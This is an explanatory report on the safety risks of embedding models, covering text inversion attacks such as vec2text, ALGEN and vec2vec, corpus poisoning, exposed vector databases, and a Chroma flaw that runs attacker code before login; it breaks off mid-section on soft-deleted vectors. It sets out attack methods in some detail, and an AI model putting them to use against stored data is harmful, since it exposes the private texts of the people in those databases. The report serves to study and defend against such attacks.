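# Safety Risks of Language Models Used for Embeddings and Retrieval

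## What does a language model do when it writes no text?

An embedding model is a language model that outputs numbers instead of text. It turns a sentence, a résumé or a whole page into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software then compares the vectors to determine which products a shopper sees, which applicants a recruiter reads about, or whether two documents are treated as duplicates. The safety risks of these systems include the recovery of private text from stored vectors, manipulation of search results, unequal ranking of people, and deliberate misuse of search. Much of the work on making language models safe deals with the text they write, but embedding models produce no text to check.

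### From text to vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of transformer layers then revises these vectors. Each layer uses attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so that "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". A model that writes text uses the revised vectors to predict the next token, while an embedding model skips the prediction and combines the token vectors into one, a step called pooling.

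*Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) compares the two usual methods. Mean pooling averages all the token vectors. Last-token pooling keeps only the final one, which makes sense because attention in most text-writing models lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so only the final token's vector reflects the whole text. Alibaba's open Qwen3 embedding models use last-token pooling, with a special end marker as the final token (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*). Google's Gemini Embedding 2 lets every token draw on every other, averages the resulting vectors and applies a final linear map to produce 3,072 numbers (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*).

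Both of these models were made by fine-tuning text-writing models, Qwen3 and Gemini, which means training them further on a narrower task. Earlier retrievers were mostly built from BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text but does not write it. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes text-writing models as increasingly replacing BERT. The older kind is still used where speed matters. *Retail Product Search* (Sonagara, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at the American retailer Target compared encoders for product search and chose a small one, because the largest beat it by only 0.0068 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1.

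### Cosine similarity and contrastive training

The usual score for how alike two texts are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a smaller angle.

For example, a query might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two passages might have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the denominator of the fraction is 1. The first passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, and the second scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48, so a search that returns one result returns the first passage. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The query and the passage don't have to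 share any words. In an example from OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide for developers, the most relevant result contains none of the words in the query.

Nothing in the formula makes a score of 0.96 mean "relevant". Contrastive training does that. Each training example pairs a query with a passage that ought to match it (the positive) and sets this pair against passages that ought not to (the negatives). In its simplest form the quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

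loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity of the query and its positive, the sum is over the negatives, whose scores are s⁻, and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly small differences in score affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the two passages above are the only ones in the example. If the positive is the passage scoring 0.96, the loss is about 0.008 and training changes the model's weights very little. If it is the passage scoring 0.48, the loss is about 4.8, and training adjusts the weights to move that passage's vector towards the query's and the other passage's vector away. Repeated over millions of pairs, these adjustments shape the whole vector space.

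What counts as a match depends on where the training pairs come from. Zhang and colleagues had a text-writing model produce about 150 million pairs, while Target takes its pairs from shoppers' behaviour. A product becomes a positive for a query if a weighted sum of purchases, additions to the cart and clicks stays high for several weeks, with purchases weighted most. It can become a negative if shoppers often saw it and never interacted with it. A high similarity score in Target's system therefore means something closer to "people who type this tend to buy that" than to "these two texts mean the same".

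### One query through the pipeline

Before anyone can search, the operator has to prepare the corpus, the collection of texts to search. The system splits long documents into chunks and computes an embedding, a list of numbers, for each chunk. By default, OpenAI's file search tool uses chunks of 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 between neighbours, and embeddings of 256 numbers. A vector database stores the embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query.

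When a query arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector. The database could then compare that vector with every stored one. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a job and people search that does this on graphics processors. Most large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search instead. One common method builds a graph that links each stored vector to some of its neighbours. The search follows these links towards the query, keeping a short list of the best candidates so far. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for finding duplicate pictures in digitised books, uses 12 links per vector in each layer of the graph and a list of 30 candidates. The method is fast because it looks at only a small part of the database, but this also means it sometimes misses the nearest vector.

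The search returns the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k results. Operators often filter these or merge them with the results of an ordinary keyword search, as Target does. Some add a reranker, a second model that takes the query and one passage together and scores the pair. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the first stage returns 50 passages and the reranker keeps three or five. LinkedIn's reranker scores the top 250. The Qwen3 reranker is still a text-writing model. It receives the query, the document and a question about whether they match, and its score comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. Reranking is more accurate than embedding search alone but slower, because the reranker must run on every pair, whereas an embedding model processes each passage once, in advance. A reranker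 also can't recover a passage that the first stage missed, since it only reorders the passages it receives.

Some programs compare a single similarity score with a fixed threshold and act on the result, rather than producing a list. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of such software, found that the popular toolkit LangChain includes a filter that treats a document as redundant at a cosine similarity of 0.95. Another toolkit, LlamaIndex, includes an evaluator that accepts an answer as correct at 0.8. Thresholds across nine such checks ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, and one of the checks merged database entries automatically.

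### Where embeddings are in use

Search is the most straightforward use. Sonagara and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Target's search system serves millions of shoppers a day. In a four-week trial, adding embeddings to keyword search raised completed orders by 0.98 percent and roughly halved the number of searches that returned no results.

Recommendation works the same way, with a person in place of the query. In *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 3 to compute one vector for each LinkedIn member and one for each post. The member's vector condenses a text that includes name, location, job and education history, and the posts the member has reacted to. For each visit, the system picks 2,000 candidate posts from hundreds of millions. VentureBeat reported that LinkedIn has since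 replaced five retrieval pipelines with one built on a language model, for a feed that reaches more than 1.3 billion members.

Recruiters use embeddings to rank applicants. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a commercial service that embeds résumés and vacancies with the smallest Qwen3 model. The service filters candidates by place and recency, then uses cosine similarity to select about 150 for a vacancy. The recruiter typically reviews about 50 of them.

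A duplicate detector treats two documents as the same if their similarity score is high enough. The New York Times built such a detector after the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of records on the financier Jeffrey Epstein in January 2026. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes each page's vector as 384 numbers from an embedding model, 64 from a coarse fingerprint of the page's image, and one constant. Two pages count as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their vectors is 0.92 or more.

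The last main use is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system gives the retrieved passages to a text-writing model to use in its answer. Google's *File search* documentation describes a tool that splits up a developer's files, indexes them, and passes the relevant pieces to Gemini. In May 2026, Solovyev and Dwivedi announced in *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal* that the tool would handle more than text and would cite pages. The text-writing model can misread good passages, which is a separate failure from the search picking the wrong ones.

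### Why the harms differ from those of generated text

When a chatbot gives dangerous instructions or insults someone, people can read the words and a filter can look for them. An embedding model outputs a row of numbers, and people see only a score or an ordered list of texts that someone else wrote. Even if every text in the list is harmless and accurate, the order of the list or what it leaves out can cause harm.

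The Times's duplicate detector could hide many pages from search results, and reporters would find it hard to notice that they were missing. Nguyen and colleagues checked a sample of 400 page pairs by hand and estimated that the detector caught 86 percent of the real duplicates, but that only 28 percent of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. Some 630,000 pages had a nearest neighbour above the threshold, so roughly 450,000 of them would be false alarms, with a wide margin of error. The example query in the paper leaves flagged pages out of the results. Many of the false alarms were closely related to another page, such as the same page with different redactions, and an investigative reporter might care a good deal about that difference. The newspaper told its reporters to check every finding against the cited documents, which is a sound way to catch invented claims but cannot recover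 pages left out of the results. A stricter threshold of 0.97 raised the share of real duplicates among the flagged pairs to 64 percent, but the detector then caught only 26 percent of all real duplicates. The team chose 0.92 based on reporters' feedback about the answers they got, which could not account for pages the reporters never saw.

Stored vectors can also outlast a chatbot's answer, which may disappear with the conversation. An operator computes a résumé's embedding once and reuses it for every vacancy, possibly for years. Vectors from different models are not comparable, so replacing the embedding model means recomputing the vectors for the whole corpus. LinkedIn does this on a cluster of 48 high-end processors that also handles the daily updates. It refreshes a member's vector within 30 minutes of new activity, but an archive of old documents has no new activity to prompt an update.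 If the archive's embedding model has a flaw, the flaw stays in the stored vectors until someone recomputes them.

### Who can do harm, and who can suffer it

Researchers have reconstructed texts from their embeddings, an attack called embedding inversion, so a thief who copies a vector database may be able to recover the texts it encodes. Raelijohn and colleagues note that operators often assume embeddings are safe to expose because no person can read them.

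An outsider can also attack the system without breaking in, by planting passages where the system will collect them, so that a search returns them for queries they should not answer. This is called corpus poisoning. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2025) lists Wikipedia, Reddit comments, open-source documentation and customer-service records among the places where an attacker could plant a passage.

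The operator chooses the model, the training pairs, the threshold and the value of k, and can cause harm through any of these choices, carelessly or deliberately. Operators are also harmed when someone steals their vectors or manipulates their results.

Users may search for material that helps them hurt others, but far more reveal too much personal information. Raelijohn and colleagues, who worked with a service where high-school students ask about homework, point out that such questions can contain a student's name and age or a relative's illness. The system turns these details into a vector along with the question.

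The person being ranked may never send a query. In the recruitment service, Chekin and colleagues made an effort to give reasons by having a second model rate each candidate on eight features, such as seniority and how recent the experience is. The recruiter can correct these ratings. But the second model runs only on the 150 or so people whom cosine similarity has already selected, so an applicant just below the cut has no rating for the recruiter to correct.

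## Can the original text be recovered from its embedding?

Short texts can often be recovered from their embeddings. Researchers have reconstructed whole sentences word for word using the vector and access to the model that produced it. How much an attacker can recover depends mostly on the length of the text and what else the attacker has.

### How much text fits in a vector

Many embedding models output 768 numbers. At 32 bits per number, one embedding holds 24,576 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 32,000), so a short text of 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, needs about 480 bits, about one-fiftieth of the embedding's capacity. At that rate, an embedding could hold about 1,640 tokens. The true limit is higher because English is much more predictable than a random string of tokens.

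A vector large enough to hold the text may still not contain all of it. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a 2024 essay by the inversion researcher Jack Morris, points out that a neural network can keep or lose information about its input but can't add any, and that its layers do lose some. One common operation, for example, replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling, which combines many token vectors into one, also loses information. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) notes that this operation is not one-to-one, so no inverse can exactly recover every possible text.

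The embedding of a short text hides only the information that the encoder discards. If "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" had exactly the same vector, nobody could tell from the vector who likes whom. Contrastive training moves the vectors of related texts closer together but doesn't require them to be identical, and Morris reports never seeing two different texts with the same vector in the experiments.

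### How vec2text works

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced an attack called vec2text. The attacker has a vector, perhaps copied from a hacked database or from a record that the database only marked as deleted, and knows which embedding model produced it. The attacker also has black-box access to that model, which means being able to send it texts and get vectors back. The aim is to find

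x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

where e is the stolen vector, φ is the embedding model and x can be any text. In words, the attacker wants the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible strings of 32 tokens, so trying them all is hopeless. vec2text makes a guess and then improves it:

1. A first model, trained on millions of texts and their embeddings, reads the stolen vector and writes a guess.
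2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its vector.
3. The attacker subtracts this vector from the stolen one, which shows how far off the guess is and in which direction.
4. A second model, the corrector, reads both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a new version.
5. The attacker returns to step 2 with the new version, for up to 50 rounds.

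In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but described Gass only as an artist, born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974. Its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target embedding. The second guess had the right profession, month and year, but gave the day as the 18th and the town as "Egeland". Its similarity was 0.99. The third guess was missing only a comma, and the fourth was identical to the original.

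The best-known result is for GTR, an open embedding model from 2021. The attack guesses the text from its embedding, then repeatedly corrects the guess. It was tested on Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, from the same collection as the training texts. The first guess was never exactly right, but after 50 rounds of correction the attack recovered 40.6 percent of the texts exactly. Exact recovery reached 92 percent when the attack also kept several candidate texts at each round.

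Two more experiments suggest that the words come from the vector. The first removed step 2, so the corrector no longer received the embedding of its latest guess. After 50 rounds, it had recovered 4.2 percent of texts exactly, compared with 52 percent for a version with this feedback. The second experiment replaced the opening guess with random tokens. After 20 rounds, the corrector had recovered 50 percent of texts exactly, almost the same as the 51.6 percent it recovered from the usual opening guess.

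The attack was inexpensive even in 2023. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's price for embedding five million training documents at $35, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the experiments using the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94 percent of the 32-token Wikipedia passages, compared with 92 percent originally. Their result confirms the measurement but doesn't show that someone else could train an equally good attack from scratch.

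Seputis and colleagues also found that the published vec2text model, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovers short texts poorly. It exactly recovered only 4.8 percent of 32-token texts from their OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings. Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9 percent, but they used a model trained on texts of that length, which they never released. On texts of about 81 tokens, the published model gave almost the same result as the original study (8.1 percent against 8.0). An attacker may therefore need to train a model for the length of text in the stolen database.

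### Newer commercial models

Both of those embedding models are now old. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied vec2text to two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and to GTR for reference. They trained a separate attack for each model on 8.8 million web passages and tested it on 800 texts in each of five categories. Every text was between 60 and 80 characters long, about one short sentence. The attack corrected a single candidate text for at most five rounds. A reconstruction counted as exact if it matched the original after ignoring capitalization and stripping whitespace.

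| Exact match, percent | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These rates are far below 92 percent, but they don't show that embeddings have become safer. Under identical settings, the attack recovered more from both commercial models than from GTR, the model behind the 92 percent figure. The attack was also much weaker this time, since it ran five rounds instead of 50 and considered no alternative candidates. It was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens but tested on far shorter texts, and the results of Seputis and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch can substantially reduce recovery.

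The health figure also needs care because the texts were chatbot requests containing words such as "doctor" or "symptom", not patient records. Many such requests follow stock patterns, and a model trained on millions of web passages can complete a stock opening with little information from the vector, although the pattern doesn't supply the name of the disease. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack with the wrong vector to measure how much the model could guess, so it's unknown how much of the recovered text came from the vector and how much from guessing.

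The results for paraphrases may reflect the same effect. Elaasar and Lopes had a text-writing model reword each general instruction, and the reworded versions were harder to recover for all three embedding models. The attack may work better on familiar phrasing, but the rewording could also have changed the difficulty in other ways.

Each figure comes from one training run, and a second run might shift any of them by an unknown amount. With 800 texts, sampling error alone makes the 47.4 figure uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. OpenAI's lead on health questions is much larger than that, but the one-point gap between Mistral and GTR on code could easily be due to chance.

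### What the attacker needs

vec2text requires millions of training pairs, and then access to the embedding model for every stolen vector. Other methods do with less of one or the other, usually at some cost in accuracy.

GEIA, an attack by Li, Xu and Song, came out a few months before vec2text and is simpler. The attacker collects texts similar to the hidden ones, gets their embeddings, and trains a small language model to produce each text from its vector. The model takes the vector in place of the first token and generates the text in one pass, with no correction. After training, the attacker needs no further access to the embedding model. GEIA is less accurate than vec2text. On everyday chat, it scored between 53 and 63 on token F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many tokens two texts share, regardless of order. On sentences from Wikipedia, it scored 34 to 37. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and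 colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* and mostly got scores within a point or two of these.

One could also use the same training pairs to train a masked diffusion model, which starts from blanks and fills them in over several passes, guided by the vector. Such a model can revise the whole text together, whereas GEIA must fix each word before generating the next.

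Some attackers can't query the embedding model and have only some leaked texts with their vectors. For this case, Huang and colleagues proposed a transfer attack in 2024. The attacker trains a substitute that imitates the hidden embedding model, then learns to invert the substitute. Raelijohn and colleagues report that on Wikipedia-based sentences embedded by an OpenAI model, the attack scored 22 on Rouge-L, compared with 14 for GEIA. Rouge-L measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, so a score of 22 means the attack failed to recover most of the wording.

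Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, cut the number of leaked pairs much further. Their attacker first trains a text generator at home, on public texts and vectors from the attacker's own embedding model. The leaked pairs serve only to connect the two vector spaces. The attacker embeds each leaked text with the home model and looks for the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖e_A − e_V W‖²

where e_V is the leaked vector of a text and e_A is the home model's vector for the same text. This is ordinary least squares, with an exact formula for the answer. Multiplying a stolen vector by W turns it into something the home generator can read. With 1,000 leaked pairs ALGEN reached a Rouge-L of about 41 on two OpenAI models, while vec2text trained on the same small number of pairs stayed below 20. The generator scored only 54 even on vectors from its own embedding model, so a better generator would probably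 make the attack stronger.

With a single leaked pair, the attack scored about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, so Chen and colleagues are generous in calling it partly successful. The score could hardly have been higher, because under the formula, a W computed from one pair turns every stolen vector into a multiple of the same home vector. The generator therefore receives nearly the same input whatever the hidden text was. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20.

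*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSinvert, a method that doesn't need pairs of texts and embeddings. An ordinary text-writing model suggests next words, and the attacker embeds each partial text and keeps those closest to the stolen vector. The search begins with the prompt "tell me a story". In later passes, the attacker prompts the model for sentences similar to the best result so far, and a correction model combines the attempts. The attacker trains this correction model once, in ten minutes, and can reuse it against any embedding model. On web passages cut to 32 tokens, ZSinvert reached a token F1 of 50 to 60, depending on the embedding model, and took 90 seconds per vector on one graphics processor.

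ZSinvert needs no training, but it makes many more calls to the embedding model for each vector than vec2text does. It keeps 30 partial texts and tries 30 next tokens for each, so one pass over a 32-token text takes up to 28,800 calls, and nine passes take up to about a quarter of a million. vec2text needs around five million calls for its training data but only a few thousand for each vector after that. With these settings, vec2text uses fewer calls in total once there are more than about twenty vectors to invert.

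Zero2Text, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines the last two ideas. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, a text-generating model proposes sentences, and the attacker sends them to the embedding model. The attacker pairs each returned vector with its sentence and uses the pair to improve a linear map between their own vector space and the embedding model's. This map helps score and select the candidate sentences.

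| Method | Text–vector pairs | Queries for each stolen vector | Training for each new embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEIA | About 100,000 | None | A text-writing model |
| vec2text | 1 to 5 million | Up to a few thousand | Two models |
| Transfer attack | About 8,000, leaked | None | A substitute embedding model and a text-writing model |
| ALGEN | 1,000 for best results, leaked | None | None, only a matrix calculation |
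| ZSinvert | None | Tens or hundreds of thousands | None |
| Zero2Text | None in advance | Yes, to build the map | None |

An attacker using GEIA or vec2text can make the training pairs of texts and embeddings by querying the embedding model, and so doesn't need leaked texts. Anyone with an account can query a commercial model.

Most of these methods assume that the attacker knows which embedding model produced the vectors, but keeping the model's name secret offers limited protection. Raelijohn and colleagues studied search systems that run on public documents and show only an unordered set of results. Their attacker runs several well-known embedding models on the same documents, sends the same queries to all of them and to the target, and rules out each model whose results differ from the target's. Good queries include strings of random letters and instructions such as "Short answer only",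 because they land in parts of the vector space far from any document, where models' results tend to differ. Some of these queries still distinguished the models when the target used a reranker. The method works only if the right model is on the attacker's list.

### Translating vectors from an unknown model

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that an attacker can learn something from vectors alone, without the matching texts, access to the model that produced them or knowledge of which model it was. Their method, vec2vec, translates vectors from the unknown model into the space of a model that the attacker controls.

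The idea relies on the distances between sentences being similar in different embedding models, even though each model gives the same sentence completely different numbers. For example, a sentence about dogs is near one about cats and far from one about tax in both models. Jha and colleagues conjecture that models trained in similar ways converge on one shared geometry, and that a program can work out how two vector spaces correspond from their shapes alone.

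The attacker embeds a large set of unrelated texts with the known model and then trains a translator between the two piles of vectors. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. This gives the translated vectors the right overall distribution, but it would also allow a translator that turned every medical text into a recipe and every recipe into a medical text. Two further conditions prevent that. A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it began, so training also reduces

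‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖²

where F₁ translates in one direction and F₂ in the other. And two texts that were similar before translation should be similar after it. When Jha and colleagues left out either condition, the translator failed completely.

Tests of vec2vec covered 20 pairings of five text embedding models, using text from Wikipedia. Translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with the known model's own vectors for the same text. Among 8,192 candidates, the right vector was the nearest 82 to 100 percent of the time. For models built on different base models, comparing the vectors without translation did no better than chance.

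Results varied much more on medical records. When the models had different base models, the right vector was nearest in only 1 to 60 percent of cases. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, was also weaker. The attacker also needs many vectors. In one pairing, accuracy was 81 percent with 50,000 vectors from the unknown model, but only 1 percent with 10,000.

Jha and colleagues then tried to extract information from the translated vectors. They compared each medical record's vector with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether the ten closest included a disease from the record. This succeeded for 9 to 36 percent of records when the vectors were translated between models with different base models, compared with 76 to 100 percent when they used the correct model without translation. They also ran ZSinvert on the translated vectors of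 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pairing of models, a language model judged that 80 percent of the reconstructions revealed something about the email. The reconstructions were rough; for example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval became a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement". An attacker could use these methods to sort a stolen database by subject and pick out some names and companies, but Jha and colleagues did not recover complete texts.

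vec2vec is also hard to train. Jha and colleagues ran each translator several times from different starting points and kept the best. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found a simpler route that runs on an ordinary processor with about 60,000 vectors. The program groups the vectors in each space into clusters and matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps by the distances between towns. The matched clusters serve as landmarks for a first set of approximate pairs, and from these the program calculates a rotation of one space onto the other and then refines it. The resulting alignment was as good as vec2vec's or better. Since a rotation is about the simplest map there is, this is strong evidence that the geometry really is shared, at least among the models tested.

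### Do embeddings reveal almost as much as the text?

The title of the vec2text paper, "Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text," is about right for short sentences in plain English, but less so for longer texts. For text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery fell from 60.9 percent at 32 tokens to 8 percent at about 81, though vec2text still recovered much of the wording of the longer texts, with a token F1 of 84. In a wider test on 15 collections, it exactly recovered 66 percent of Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, it got about half of the tokens right and little of their order.

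Morris and colleagues tested texts of at most 128 tokens, while many search systems embed much longer chunks. By default, OpenAI's file search tool compresses 800 tokens into 256 numbers. At 32 bits each, these numbers hold 8,192 bits, but 800 arbitrary tokens need about 12,000, so the vector can't encode every possible text of that length. Real English needs fewer bits, so exact recovery may still be possible, but results on single sentences don't establish that it is. Short texts such as search queries, chat messages and job titles are most at risk.

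Recovery also depends on the subject matter. Morris and colleagues trained vec2text on Wikipedia and tested it on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. It recovered 26 percent of the notes exactly, compared with 92 percent for Wikipedia text. It recovered common clinical words such as "arrived" and "transferred" more reliably than specialist ones such as "hypoxic". Seputis and colleagues found a larger drop on several unfamiliar collections than the original paper had reported. On biomedical articles, they got a BLEU score, which measures shared short sequences of words from 0 to 100, of 8.6 instead of 22.8. They suspect that the original team used better-trained models for these tests, and note that some of that team's samples contained only 90 texts.

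Vec2text recovered 89 percent of full names in the hospital notes, which were real notes with invented names to protect patients. Some of its errors were small, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson" in one note. GEIA did much worse. When Tragoudaras and colleagues repeated that attack, it recovered 26 to 51 percent of the names of people, places and organisations in casual chat, but only 12 to 17 percent in Wikipedia sentences. The chat collection contains 1,425 different names and the Wikipedia collection more than 46,000, so the attack on chat had probably seen most of its names many times in training.

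Passwords are a harder test, because they often have no meaning and a single wrong character makes a recovered password useless. Seputis and colleagues embedded passwords from a 2015 leak with text-embedding-ada-002. The published vec2text model, which had not been trained on passwords, recovered 36 percent of the easy ones, such as "mafia4", 22 percent of the medium ones and 4 percent of the hard ones. The version for GTR embeddings recovered none, and the researchers could not explain why.

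Tragoudaras and colleagues also tested whether an embedding can reveal names that were not in the embedded text. They took Wikipedia sentences from an embedding model's training data, blanked out the names and embedded what remained. A GEIA model given the resulting vector rated the true names as clearly more likely than plausible substitutes, but without the vector it rated the two almost equally. They conclude that the vector carries sensitive information from training. But most of the gap arose because the vector made the substitutes less likely, while it made the true names only slightly more likely. Rating a true name above a false one is also much easier than generating the true name.

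An attacker can learn what an email is about without recovering its exact words. Zhang and colleagues ran ZSinvert on Enron emails and had GPT-4 judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. It found leaks in 82 to 92 percent of emails, depending on the embedding model. This is a low bar, since revealing the general topic counts as a leak. But one garbled reconstruction also revealed that the recipient had been promoted to "MD", and another preserved the place name St Lucie and the fact that a picture was making money. The embedding model with the highest leakage rate, 92 percent, also had the lowest token F1, 22, so word overlap alone would have understated the attack's success.

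## What leaks from vector databases in practice?

Most of the leaks that security companies have found in real vector databases involved readable text stored beside the vectors. The databases returned this text to anyone who connected, so nobody needed to reconstruct it from the vectors. Researchers have also recovered personal details from deleted vectors and learned information from search results alone, but only in experiments on systems they had set up themselves.

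### Readable text beside the vectors

Vector databases usually keep readable text next to each vector, because a search has to show people passages, not numbers. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* names Milvus, Qdrant, Chroma and Weaviate as popular examples. The company looked for unprotected vector databases in 2024 and found 30 servers with corporate or private data, according to BetaNews' *Publicly available GenAI development apps open to exploitation* (2024). The servers held email conversations, customers' personal details, financial records and résumés. Most of the owners blocked access after Legit Security contacted them. Orca Security's *Vector Database Security Risks* reports medical records, biometric data and login credentials in exposed databases on several platforms.

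UpGuard (2025), another security company, measured how common such exposure is for Chroma, an open-source vector database. In April 2025 it found 1,170 Chroma servers reachable from the internet. Its researchers requested a list of collections (Chroma's groups of documents) from each server, then the contents of those collections. About a third of the servers (406) returned data without a login. The rest returned an error or had no data.

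Far fewer than 406 of these servers leaked private data. Most contained experiments with little unique data, and some held information businesses would give any customer, such as the amenities of hotels and apartments in India. One server contained logs of customer-support chats and seemed to belong to a firm that helps online shops rank higher in search results.

The most notable case was a database belonging to My Jedai, a very small Russian company whose customers build their own chatbots. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes 341 collections on a server in Estonia. The first samples were about mysticism and technical support. UpGuard then searched for "gmail.com" and found thousands of survey answers from Canva Creators, the Australian company Canva's programme for designers. The answers included 571 different email addresses, each with the person's country and opinions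 on matters such as royalties. Other collections held chat messages from Russian technology companies, with links that anyone could use to open shared files.

UpGuard notified My Jedai on 1 May 2025, and the company secured the database by the next day. A criminal could have used the answers to write convincing messages that appeared to come from Canva, but UpGuard doesn't report that anyone did. It couldn't explain how the survey had ended up in the database. A My Jedai customer may have uploaded it so that a chatbot could summarise the results.

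Chroma's defaults make this kind of mistake easy. According to documentation quoted by UpGuard, Chroma requires no authentication unless the operator enables it. Chroma also says it removed built-in authentication in version 1.0.0, released in March 2025, so operators have to supply their own. Elasticsearch, an older database, also used to have no authentication by default, and UpGuard says its makers changed this because of frequent leaks.

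### A flaw that bypasses the login

A login doesn't protect every Chroma server. In *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, Tonglet (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer described a flaw (CVE-2026-45829) that lets an attacker take control of the server program without logging in.

The flaw is in how Chroma loads embedding models. When a client creates a collection, it can tell the server which model to download from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Some models come with their own Python code, and a setting in the client's request allows the server to run it. Because the server loads the model before checking the login, an attacker can publish a model containing malicious code and send a request that names it without logging in. The server eventually rejects the request, but by then the code has run and the attacker can read the server's access keys and all the data on its disk.

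Tonglet found that 73 percent of the Chroma servers visible on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, the versions affected by the flaw. The share an attacker could take over is probably lower, because only the Python server has the flaw. Chroma also has a Rust server, which its ready-made Docker packages have used since version 1.0.0, and Tonglet recommends switching to it. Operators who keep the Python server can limit network access to trusted clients.

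There is no sign of a patch. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2026), the company reported the flaw to Chroma on 17 February 2026 and tried to make contact three more times. The advisory's timeline lists no response before HiddenLayer published the flaw on 18 May. Version 1.5.8 was vulnerable, and Hadrian, another security company, found the same code in version 1.5.9. OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, a public register of software flaws, has two entries for the flaw, and neither lists a fix.

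Two related flaws also affect versions up to 1.5.9, though both require a login. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026) describes how any logged-in user can read, change or delete every other customer's collections on the same server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) describes how a user with permission to update a collection can run code on the server. Tonglet demonstrated the attack that needs no login, but reported no victims.

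### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

When a person asks an operator to erase a record, as European law often entitles them to do, the vector may stay in the database even after the operator deletes the record and searches stop returning it. Many vector databases search by following links between neighbouring vectors, and removing a vector breaks the paths that run through it. To avoid repairing those paths, the database marks the record as deleted and leaves it out of results, a practice called soft deletion.

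In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested what a thief could recover from a copy of the database files. The thief might be an employee or someone who has found an old backup. The researchers embedded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts with GTR, the open embedding model used in the best-known inversion experiments, loaded them into three systems, and then treated 500 of the records as deleted.

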